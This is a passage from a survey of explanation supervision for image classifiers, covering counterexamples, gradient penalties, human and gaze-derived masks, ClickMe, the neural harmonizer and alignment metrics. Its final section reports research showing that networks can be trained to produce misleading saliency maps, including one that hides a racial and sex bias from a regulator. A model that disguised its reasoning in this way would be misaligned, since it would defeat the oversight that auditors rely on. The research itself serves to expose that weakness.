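CAIPI converts each correction into counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but different pixel values in the part marked as irrelevant. It therefore needs no explanation loss. Zaidan and colleagues instead altered the relevant part of each example.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose an image has the inputs (1, 1), where the first measures the object and the second a decoy. Two counterexamples replace the decoy's value, giving (1, −1) and (1, 0.5). If both lie exactly on the classifier's margin, they have the same score, so w₁ − w₂ = w₁ + 0.5w₂, and therefore w₂ = 0.

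Teso and Kersting suggest choosing the new value at random, using some alternative, or copying it from another image of the same class. The last option fails if the whole class shares the shortcut, because it replaces one coloured patch with another.

Counterexamples were tested on Fashion-MNIST with decoy squares, using software instead of a person to correct every training image. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image and 85% with three. The input-gradient penalty also reached 85%. Counterexamples have the advantage of working with any classifier, including those without gradients.

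In another test, Teso and Kersting used the small coloured images from *Right for the Right Reasons*, which a classifier can sort by either the corners or the top row. They trained two linear classifiers (support vector machines) with different penalties. Corrections moved the classifier whose penalty favours using few inputs towards whichever rule the simulated user preferred, but had little effect on the one whose penalty tends to spread weight over many inputs.

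CAIPI's way of picking images may also be poorly suited to finding shortcuts. A network that relies on coloured patches classifies a benign lesion with a patch with high confidence, so CAIPI would be slow to show that image to a person.

Teso and Kersting also studied how explanations affect trust. They showed 17 students a simulated classifier that made the same predictions in three sessions. After the session without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when the explanations came to match the correct rule and 12% when they did not. The students made no corrections and couldn't check whether the explanations were faithful, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could have led to the same trust.

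### Diseased leaves on a telltale background

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied interactive learning to plant research, using 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves. Of these, 504 were from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants infected with a fungus. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. The camera recorded many wavelengths between 380 and 1,010 nanometres, including some beyond the visible range.

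A network trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which is the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected leaves. This was suspiciously high, because about half of the infected leaves had no visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves.

A biologist reviewed the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. Schramowski and colleagues applied this one decision to the whole dataset by making a mask of the leaf tissue in each image. They then trained with a version of the gradient penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They had no images without the shortcut, so they chose λ by looking at the resulting maps.

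Balanced accuracy on the original images fell from 99% to 95%, and the maps now highlighted leaf tissue, including the disease spots. To check the network's behaviour, they replaced the test images' backgrounds with a uniform value.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average value of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

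The ordinary network's result depended heavily on the replacement value. With the second value, it did no better than guessing. The corrected network was more stable but still lost 8 to 13 points, either because it partly used the background or because the altered images were unfamiliar.

The correction failed for a second network, which received only the red, green and blue channels. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none produced acceptable maps in every training run. They point out that the corrected first network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range. Even when human guidance rules out the wrong evidence, the image must contain enough relevant evidence to replace it.

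They also repeated the trust study with 106 participants. Trust rose with the simulated classifier's accuracy when it gave correct explanations or none. When the explanations converged to a wrong rule, trust did not rise significantly even as accuracy reached 100%.

### Six methods under good and bad feedback

Friedrich and colleagues describe all interactive feedback methods as combinations of four modules, which select examples, explain predictions, obtain feedback and revise the model. They compared six methods on images of digits and clothing that contained decoy squares. Software supplied the feedback in every case.

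Three of the methods penalise saliency on the square. One measures saliency with input gradients, one with Grad-CAM and one with influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training image would alter the network. CDEP penalises the square's contribution. HINT rewards Grad-CAM maps that match a mask of the relevant object. The sixth method uses counterexamples, in which random values replace the square.

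The table gives test accuracy with correct masks, then the difference in digit accuracy between training with poor masks and ordinary training. Half masks covered half of the intended region. Arbitrary masks covered neither the digit nor the square, so they should have made no difference. Training time is for digits, as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Half masks | Arbitrary masks | Training time |
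|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | – | – | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | +19.6 | +3.3 | 5.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | +9.5 | −4.2 | 3.0 |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | +17.2 | −22.1 | 10.5 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.9 | +17.8 | 4.7 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | +17.7 | +4.1 | 3.0 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | +6.7 | +0.3 | 1.9 |

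CDEP improved by 18.2 points with correct masks and almost as much with arbitrary ones. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it fails a basic check, since its benefit on this task hardly depends on what the user marks. Its λ was 1,000,000, so the penalty may have acted as a general restraint on the network. With the influence penalty, by contrast, arbitrary masks sometimes reduced the network to guessing.

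Half masks were a particular problem for counterexamples, because the altered copies still contained half of the square. Counterexamples also needed many more corrected images than the gradient penalty.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that HINT failed on clothing because rewarding a model for using the right region doesn't stop it from also using the wrong one. But that can't be the full explanation, because HINT gained 21 points on clothing with half masks. All the figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Friedrich and colleagues chose each λ by accuracy on the test images, which a developer whose images all contain the shortcut couldn't do.

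They also measured a wrong-reason score, the share of the marked shortcut region where saliency exceeds a threshold. On digits, the gradient penalty and the Grad-CAM penalty each lowered the score by the largest proportion for the kind of saliency map used in their training. The gradient penalty reduced it from 23.1% to zero for input gradients and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. HINT also trains on Grad-CAM maps, but it raised the Grad-CAM score from 38.7% to 46.8%. In the full results table, 5 of the 54 scores rose, despite the caption's claim that the score fell for every method on every dataset.

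On skin-lesion photographs, better explanation maps did not improve accuracy. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced its own wrong-reason score from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on test images without patches stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues also built a test set that kept the same malignant images but had a patch in every benign one. The ordinary network scored 4.6 points higher on this set than on the set without patches. The difference was 3.9 points with the Grad-CAM penalty and 6.1 with the original gradient penalty. By this measure, the penalized networks used the patches about as much as the ordinary network did.

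### Tools for redrawing saliency maps

Some researchers have asked people to make the corrections. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in COCO photographs, where objects such as bicycles can act as shortcuts. One annotator examined the network's Grad-CAM maps for 750 validation images and judged whether each highlighted area showed enough to identify the person's gender and whether it included anything irrelevant. A map counted as reasonable if it showed enough and included nothing irrelevant.

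The annotator redrew the map whenever it was unreasonable or the prediction was wrong, producing 295 masks. Further training used the GRADIA loss, which lets the developer weight images differently, for example by emphasising the map over the label when the network predicted the right label for a bad reason.

Gao and colleagues compared four sets of masks. Three other people then judged the maps for 750 test images, and the majority decided.

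| Maps redrawn | Masks | Accuracy | Maps judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.1% | 45.2% |
| For wrong predictions | 119 | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| Unreasonable maps | 232 | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| Both | 295 | 82.9% | 81.6% |

The first 119 masks produced three quarters of the improvement in the maps, and finding the images for those masks required only labels. With all the masks, the number of test images that the network classified correctly for an unreasonable reason fell from 310 to 104. The network classified only six more test images correctly, which is not a statistically significant gain, but test images from the same collection as the training images may not reveal that a network relies on a shortcut.

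Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a tool called DeepFuse to speed up this work. It uses Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines 80 kinds of everyday object, to find what each saliency map covers. The user states which kinds are relevant. DeepFuse then sorts the maps into reasonable and unreasonable, and proposes a new outline for each unreasonable map, which the user can accept or redraw.

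Twelve people with experience building image classifiers tried DeepFuse on another network for telling men from women. Sun and colleagues had planted a shortcut by adding a green star to a third of the training images of men. In the validation and test images, the star appeared on every woman and no man. The participants took 25 minutes on average to review 500 validation images, about three seconds each.

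| Network | Test accuracy | Maps judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Further training, labels only | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Further training with corrected maps, average of 12 | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Most of the gain came from further training without any corrected maps. If that training used the validation images, as seems likely, the network could have learned the reverse shortcut, that a star means a woman. The test images can't reveal this, because a network that followed the reverse rule would classify all of them correctly. The additional four points from the corrected maps are also uncertain. Sun and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but they compared twelve corrected networks with a single baseline network, so their significance test doesn't account for how much the baseline would vary between training runs.

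The participants' comments are more informative about practical use. Half of the participants worried that people would disagree about which areas are relevant, and five doubted the approach would work for large datasets. In earlier interviews, one engineer whose classifier had more than 4,000 classes reported being able to check only a few major ones. Another said that outside annotators would need training, which adds to the cost. Sun and colleagues suggest limiting each user to an hour of work and at most thousands of images.

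Judging maps can take even longer than correcting them. Gao and colleagues estimated that rating four maps for each of 750 images at ten seconds per map would take more than eight hours. Their participants spread the work over five days on average.

### Using gaze as a mask

An eye tracker can collect guidance while experts do their normal work. It records the position and duration of each fixation, a moment when the gaze rests on one point. Software then places a blurred spot at every fixation, weighted by duration, and adds the spots into a heat map. That map can serve as the target of an explanation loss, like the markings in CYBORG. This method suits radiologists because they already examine every image closely and their time is too expensive to spend drawing outlines.

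However, the gaze map records where someone looked, which may differ from what they relied on. Suppose a radiologist spends six seconds searching both lungs for a tumour, finds nothing, and then needs one second to recognise an enlarged heart. About 86% of the map's weight falls on the lungs, although the diagnosis depends on the heart. An explanation loss that pushed the network to match this map would teach it to diagnose an enlarged heart mainly from the lungs.

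Other errors in gaze data come from how people see. People can notice a large shape without looking straight at it, and they may stare at something because it is confusing. They also read labels and look at medical devices, which are typical shortcuts for X-ray classifiers. For a healthy patient, the evidence is the absence of disease everywhere, so no single region explains the label.

Some of these errors are avoidable. If the radiologist dictates a report while reading the image, software can keep only the fixations made around the time they mention a finding. A loss can also treat areas without fixations as unmarked instead of irrelevant, as RES does with the areas its annotators skip. Participants in CYBORG instead deliberately marked the regions behind their decisions, as do players of the online game ClickMe. Marking takes extra time, but it lets people identify the evidence directly,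 although they may not always know what influenced them.

### Guidance from language

A written description can apply to thousands of images. GALS (Petryk et al., 2022) uses a model trained on images and text to turn a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" into an attention map for each image. This map replaces the human mask in the explanation loss, so nobody has to draw one, but somebody still has to know which object matters. The map can also inherit the image-text model's shortcuts. If that model learned from pictures in which ducks usually swim, its map for "duck" may include the water.

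Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of using language without any spatial map. In the first, a language model converts a description of each class into a list of numbers. An additional loss compares the similarities between images in a batch with the similarities between their descriptions:

alignment loss = (1/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

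Here N is the number of images, and S_v and S_l are tables of pairwise similarities among the image features and among the descriptions, respectively. The second way passes all image features through a frozen part of a language model, inserted between the image network and the final classifier, and adds no loss.

They tested both on Waterbirds and on a version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the CelebA training images, most women are blonde and most men are not, so a network can use hair colour to predict gender. The table shows accuracy for each group.

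| Test group | Ordinary training | Class descriptions | Frozen language block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde women | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Women with other hair | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Men without blond hair | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Blond men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
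| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |

On CelebA, both methods reduced the effect of hair colour. The gap between blonde women and other women shrank from 64 points to 48 with class descriptions and to 43 with the language block. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose in every group, but the gap between waterbirds on water and on land grew slightly, from 64 to 67 points with the language block. That network still misclassified four out of five waterbirds on land as landbirds. Gowda and colleagues report a 66% improvement for this group with a frozen language block, but that is a relative figure, and the absolute gain is less than eight points.

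The language itself may also contribute little. With two classes, all images in a class share one description, so the target similarity is 1 for every pair from the same class and a single other value for every pair from different classes, whatever the images show. The descriptions therefore affect the loss only through that second value. The loss mostly pulls images of the same class together, including waterbirds on water and on land, which could help without any knowledge of birds. The frozen block receives no description of the task.

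### Cost and typical errors

The sources of guidance fail in different ways, so the cheapest one is not always the best value.

| Source | Human effort | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marking wrong parts of an explanation | A few marks per image | Misses shortcuts that the explanation doesn't show |
| A rule turned into masks by software | One decision, plus a way to find the region | Can't exclude shortcuts within the permitted region |
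| Redrawn saliency maps | About three seconds per image with suggested outlines | Rough borders, and disagreement about what is relevant |
| Gaze | Little beyond normal work, but needs an eye tracker | Includes areas searched without result |
| Attention from an image-text model | One phrase per task or class | Inherits that model's shortcuts |
| Class descriptions | One description per class | Can't say where to look |

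Automatic outlining saves effort only when the segmentation software recognises the object. Mask R-CNN can outline a person but not the signs of lung disease, which are not among the 80 kinds of object it recognises. The Segment Anything Model is not limited to a fixed list, but Hong and colleagues found that it can outline the wrong thing. The rule for the leaf images avoided both problems because the software only had to separate tissue from agar.

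Consistent errors in masks are more dangerous than random ones. If annotators draw some borders too wide and others too narrow, the errors partly cancel out over many images. But when an image-text model includes the water in every duck's mask, the explanation loss rewards the network for using the water as a shortcut. Checking a sample of the masks by hand would reveal such errors, and it takes far less work than drawing them all.

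## Training ImageNet classifiers to use the image regions people use

Most explanation supervision targets a particular shortcut, such as a coloured patch or a telltale background. A group of researchers, mainly at Brown University, wants networks to recognise objects in general from the image regions people use. They work with ImageNet, whose categories range from dog breeds to shovels, so no single rule could identify the relevant regions in every image. They needed guidance on individual images, far more than a few annotators could outline.

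### The ClickMe game

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected this guidance with an online game called ClickMe. The player sees an image labelled with its category and paints the parts most useful for recognising the object. A neural network classifies the image from the painted parts alone. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earn more points, and the best players won gift cards.

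Over about eight months in 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. The maps tend to highlight small, distinctive parts, such as the faces of animals and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles. Two players' maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different images. The players don't seem to have learned tricks that worked only on their partner, since the 200 most frequent players succeeded as often in the first half of their rounds as in the second.

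Linsley and colleagues tested whether the painted parts are enough for people to recognise what an image shows. They gave 120 participants 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden image showed an animal. Accuracy reached its maximum with 6% of the pixels showing when the visible parts came from ClickMe maps, but participants needed the whole image to reach it when the parts came from maps of what people look at without a task. The painted parts are therefore enough to tell animals from other things, although recognising a particular breed of dog may take more.

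### Attention modules trained on the maps

The first network trained on ClickMe maps was a ResNet-50 with attention modules in six of its layers. Each module multiplies every feature in every grid cell by a number between −1 and 1. The attention map A records the overall size of the multipliers in each cell, and the loss compares it with the ClickMe map R, reduced to the same 14 by 14 grid:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₗ ‖ R/‖R‖ − Aₗ/‖Aₗ‖ ‖

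where l runs over the six layers. Dividing each map by its own length removes differences in overall scale.

The table shows results for networks trained only on ClickMe images. Agreement is the rank correlation between the network's map and a player's map, divided by the correlation between two players' maps.

| Network | Classification error | Agreement with players |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 44% |
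| ResNet-50, features matched to ClickMe maps | 61.3% | 31% |
| With attention modules, no maps | 53.9% | 64% |
| With attention modules and rectangles around the painted areas | 58.1% | 76% |
| With attention modules and ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 89% |

The ClickMe maps gave the lowest error and the highest agreement, but in the other rows the two didn't always improve together. Rectangles raised agreement by 12 percentage points and error by four. Matching the features of a plain ResNet-50 to the maps lowered its error slightly but reduced agreement to 31%. Maps of two unrelated images would also score 31%, since 0.18 divided by 0.58 is 0.31.

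The benefit was smaller with all of ImageNet, where 15% of the images had a map. There, ClickMe maps reduced the error from 27.3% to 26.2%, and rectangles made almost no difference.

As with attention branch networks, a dark area on the attention map may still supply evidence. The network adds each module's output to features that bypass the module, so information from a dark cell can reach the next layer. The map also omits signs, so a cell looks the same whether the module keeps its features or reverses their sign.

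### Accuracy and agreement in 84 networks

Such a comparison doesn't require attention modules, because every differentiable network has input gradients. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the gradient maps of 84 existing networks with ClickMe maps. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two halves of the players.

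DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement, at only 38%. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an agreement of 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which classified 63% of images correctly. Half of the networks did no better than the average of all ClickMe maps, a single fixed map that highlights the centre. Since ImageNet objects are usually near the centre, a low positive agreement is weak evidence that a network uses the same parts as people.

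Noise in the gradient maps could explain some of the decline. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that gradients often contain fine-grained noise and that the best way to filter it depends on the architecture. Newer architectures could therefore score lower because their maps are noisier. But Fel and colleagues found the same decline after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, which should remove most fine noise. They also found it with maps of 200 other images from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both players were human.

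Their third test did not use saliency maps of the networks. They showed 199 people greyscale images of animals and vehicles, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against a background of noise. They gave the networks the same task and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. The more accurate networks were again less like people, and BagNet-33 was the most similar. Noisy gradients are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline.

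### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues developed a training method called the neural harmonizer to increase agreement without losing accuracy. It adds an explanation loss to ordinary ImageNet training:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g is the network's gradient map for the image, φ is the ClickMe map, and the last term is the usual penalty on the weights θ. The explanation loss processes both maps in three steps:

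1. Pᵢ produces a series of versions of the map. The first is the original, and each later one is a blurred and smaller copy of the one before.
2. The function z standardises each version by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. The plus sign keeps the positive part, replacing every value below zero with zero.

The smaller versions are useful because players paint with a wide brush. If a network's saliency peaks a few pixels from the players' peak, the full-size maps differ as much as if the peaks were far apart. In a smaller version, both peaks fall in the same cell.

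Standardising is necessary because the two maps have different units. A ClickMe value is the probability that players painted a pixel, while a gradient is a change in score per change in pixel value. Gradients also vary greatly in size between networks and between images. Without standardising, the loss would also penalise differences in scale, which are irrelevant to whether the network and people use the same regions.

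Suppose an image has four pixels and the ClickMe map is (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0). Standardising the map and setting negative values to zero gives (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0). A gradient map of (0.008, 0.004, 0, 0) has values a hundred times smaller but gives the same result, so its loss is zero. A gradient map of (0.002, 0.002, 0.008, 0), which peaks on the third pixel, gives (0, 0, 1.67, 0) and a loss of 2.27.

Taking the positive part removes the negative values, which mark pixels of below-average importance. Differences among these pixels, such as whether 2% or 5% of players painted a piece of sky in a bird photo, are mostly noise.

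These choices also let the network keep some reliance on the background, as long as it relies more on the painted parts. Adding the same amount to every pixel of a map leaves its standardised version unchanged, so (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) also has a loss of zero. The gradient penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*, by contrast, pushes the background's gradient towards zero.

Taken literally, the formula would also discard any pixel that would raise the score if darkened, however much that pixel mattered. It defines g as the plain gradient, which is negative at such pixels, and keeps only the positive part. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which Fel and colleagues cite as their method, avoid this by using absolute values.

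For images without a ClickMe map, training uses the cross-entropy and the weight penalty but omits the explanation loss. This lets the network learn from all 1.28 million ImageNet images, although fewer than one in six has a map.

### Results of harmonizing

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 changed the most. Its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0's agreement rose a lot, but its accuracy barely rose.

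*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) later reported 14 harmonized networks, including several versions of two newer architectures with different values of λ.

| Harmonized network | λ | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with players |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
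| ConvNeXt Tiny, six versions | 1 to 10 | 75.4% to 75.9% | 71.1% to 74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny, four versions | 1 to 10 | 78.1% to 78.6% | 45.3% to 59.0% |

Increasing the weight of the explanation loss made little difference to ConvNeXt. For MaxViT, raising λ from 1 to 10 increased agreement by 14 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. All these networks are well below the 85.8% accuracy of the best network in the original comparison, so the results show that harmonizing works at moderate accuracy. They don't show whether the most accurate networks could reach the same agreement without losing accuracy.

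It is less clear that the human maps caused the gains in accuracy. Fel and colleagues checked that their training settings reproduced published results for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but they don't report doing so for the transformer. They also don't report training a network with shuffled maps, which would show how much of the gain depends on the maps' content. In other studies, arbitrary or inverted guidance produced a good part of the benefit, as with CDEP on decoy digits and SAGE on synthetic faces.

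The rise in agreement also depends on the kind of saliency map. Agreement did not rise for attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. Its correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one. Fel and colleagues suggest that harmonizing changes how the network combines visual information but not where it directs attention.

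The test with partly visible objects gives better evidence that the networks changed internally. The harmonized ViT became more like people in this test, although it hadn't been trained on the task. But the images showed only the parts that people consider important, with noise everywhere else, so the test could show that the network uses those parts well, but not that it would ignore a misleading background.

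In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used the internal values of networks to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. On average, six harmonized networks made better predictions than the best of 135 others. Training did not directly target this gain, because the explanation loss doesn't use neural data. However, the recordings came from two monkeys who saw 14 images each, and the researchers had chosen the neurons for their response to faces. The harmonized networks also explained only 50% to 60% of the variance.

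*Adversarial Alignment* also tested small image changes computed to make a network give a different answer. For harmonized networks, these changes fell mostly on the features people use, such as a monkey's face. This is an almost direct result of the training, because the method for computing the changes follows the gradient. The size of the change needed to alter the answer is more informative. It averaged 14.7 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 24.0 for a ResNet-50 trained specifically to resist such changes, though the resistant network was 14% less accurate on ImageNet.

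### Newer networks and other ways to align them

Agreement with ClickMe maps has continued to fall in newer networks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks from a public library, 30% of which matched human accuracy on ImageNet. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes had the highest agreement, about 50%. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which increasingly used background textures and even written labels in the image. Training data and methods helped predict agreement among less accurate networks, but not among more accurate ones.

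The largest networks are hard to harmonize because training them takes so much compute. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls full training with an explanation loss impractical for modern large-scale models and applies such losses only when fine-tuning an existing network.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) also used fine-tuning, but trained the attention weights of a ViT-B/16 on maps of where people look. The network's attention became more like human attention on five measures, and Knights compared it with a control network trained on shuffled maps. Accuracy stayed about the same on ImageNet, on corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a harder test with objects in unusual settings. Knights presents this as alignment without a loss of accuracy, but it also means that more human-like attention didn't help the network recognise objects in unfamiliar conditions.

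Another approach aligns a network's internal representations with human ones instead of guiding which image regions it uses. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that this improved networks' accuracy on some altered versions of ImageNet about as much as adversarial training did, although robustness was not the aim.

### Measuring agreement without training on it

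Bang and colleagues use the agreement between saliency maps and human annotations to evaluate networks, not to train them. Their measure, explanation alignment, compares the two for each image with intersection over union and the pointing game, then averages the results over the dataset. They argue that a developer can detect a shortcut this way without suspecting it beforehand, because the developer only needs to know the correct region.

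Their experiment with coloured squares beside digits supports this. The network trained with the colour code rarely had its brightest point on the digit, which would have alerted a developer who knew nothing about the squares. The developer could then have found the cause by checking where the brightest point was instead. It was in the square in 93.7% of images, compared with none for the network trained with random colours.

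A second experiment used CelebA portraits to train networks to recognise smiles. In the biased training set, black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The test set had the same bias at 10 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy, biased test set | Accuracy, balanced test set | Brightest point on the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% |
| Biased | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% |

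The biased network performed slightly better on the biased test set, but its Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth. Its accuracy on the two rare combinations of hair and expression was 15% and 47%.

The next experiment makes that result harder to interpret. Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the balanced data, and all three were 92% or 93% accurate. This time they compared the maps with several parts of the face.

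| Network | Brightest point on the mouth | On the nose | On the hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% |

Network B scored almost as low on the mouth as the biased network, although its training data contained no link between hair and smiling. A developer who checked only the mouth would have suspected both networks of bias. The score for hair could help tell them apart, but someone would first have to suspect hair to measure it. The difference between A and B may also be smaller than it looks, because a Grad-CAM cell over the nose can depend on pixels from the mouth just below it.

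### A survey of 195 ImageNet networks

Bang and colleagues also compared saliency maps from 195 ImageNet networks with the boxes that mark each object. The saliency method greatly affected the scores. Intersection over union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to only 150 of the networks. The choice of metric mattered much less, as intersection over union and the pointing game had a rank correlation of 0.902.

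Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Their gradient maps often highlight whole rectangular patches, so Bang and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds of network directly. The same problem may contribute to the falling agreement with ClickMe maps, because many of the newest networks are transformers. Some architectures need a different saliency method. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies the ClickMe test to classifiers built on top of an image-generating network, and changes how it computes saliency so that that network's gradients don't dominate the maps.

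Some accurate networks in the survey had low agreement, and some with high agreement were inaccurate. Bang and colleagues also tested whether agreement predicts how well a network adapts to a new task. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal values to recognise CIFAR-100 images, using one example per category. Agreement on ImageNet did not correlate with accuracy on this task, so the result does not support the idea that networks with more human-like maps generalise better. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-100 may be a poor test, because its small images usually contain a single object and little background that a network could wrongly rely on.

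### The same region for different reasons

High agreement with human maps could mean that a network recognises objects as people do, but two problems weaken this inference.

People can recognise the same object from different features. For example, someone can identify a zebra by its stripes when its head is hidden. A ClickMe map records which parts players chose to paint in a few seconds, and averaging over players favours the most popular choice. If most players painted the head, a network that relies on the stripes would match the map poorly. Harmonizing would then train it to depend more on the head, even though the stripes are also good evidence.

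The opposite error is more serious for safety. Bang and colleagues point out that a network could look at an apple and use only its colour, because every apple in the training data was red. A simple classifier shows how completely a saliency map can miss this. Let rᵢ be the redness of pixel i, and let the score for "apple" be

score = Σᵢ max(0, rᵢ − 0.5)

The gradient with respect to redness is 1 at every pixel redder than 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. For a red apple on a green lawn, the gradient map covers the apple exactly, so its intersection over union with the apple's outline is 1. The same classifier would give a red ball a high score and a green apple zero.

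Fel and colleagues distinguish where the important features are from how an observer uses them, and their data show that a network's agreement with people can differ between the two. Across the networks they had not harmonized, agreement with ClickMe maps correlated at 0.51 with human-like decisions on partly visible objects. For agreement with Clicktionary maps, the correlation was 0.21, which is not statistically significant, although the researchers had used those same maps to choose which pixels to reveal. The images were also greyscale, so detecting a classifier that relies on colour would take a different test, such as showing it a green apple.

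## Does the network's behaviour change, or only its explanation?

Training can reduce an explanation loss by making the network stop using a shortcut, or by changing the saliency map while the network still uses the shortcut. The main objection to explanation supervision is that a developer who sees better maps can't tell which has happened.

A saliency map can change while the classifier's predictions stay the same. For example, suppose a linear classifier's score is 3d + s, where d is the shade of a decoy and s is the value of one pixel on the object. The gradient is 3 on the decoy and 1 on the object, so 25% of the saliency lies on the object. If two other pixels on the object, u and v, have equal values in every image, adding 10(u − v) to the score changes no prediction. But it adds a gradient of size 10 on each of those pixels, so 21 of the map's 24 units of saliency, or 88%, now lie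 on the object. A loss on the share of saliency inside a mask would improve greatly, although the classifier relies on the decoy exactly as before.

This trick doesn't satisfy the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, because the gradient on the decoy is still 3. But a network can satisfy that penalty and still use the decoy if its output jumps suddenly as the decoy changes but is flat at the training images.

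### Saliency maps changed on purpose

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that large networks can learn misleading maps too. They took networks that already classified ImageNet photographs and trained them further on

total loss = classification loss + λ · (1/d) ‖h − m‖²

where h is the saliency map, d is its number of values and m is a mask. This is an ordinary explanation loss with a squared distance. The mask, however, marked the frame of the picture, which rarely shows the object.

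The table shows the results of applying this loss to Grad-CAM maps. A map counts as moved if its average squared distance from the mask is at most 0.2. The last column applies the same criterion to layer-wise relevance propagation, which the training did not target.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM maps moved | Relevance maps moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 5.8% |
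| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 0.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 0.4% |

These results are on validation images, so the networks had learned a general way of producing false maps. In another version, the loss lowered the saliency of whichever pixels had been most important. A third version swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked on most pictures for ResNet-50 and on almost none for DenseNet-121.

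Heo, Joo and Moon trained a DenseNet-121 to hide its most important pixels, then tested whether its reasoning had changed along with its maps. They altered parts of each image in the order of importance given by the original network's map. The score fell almost identically for the original and manipulated networks, which suggests that both relied on the same parts. When they followed the manipulated network's map instead, the score fell less than when they altered parts at random.

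Somebody might deliberately change a network's explanation to hide its bias. In one example, a network that predicted people's income gave high importance to race and sex. After further training, its explanation no longer showed this, and its accuracy was essentially the same. A regulator who had only the new network and its explanations would see no sign of the bias.

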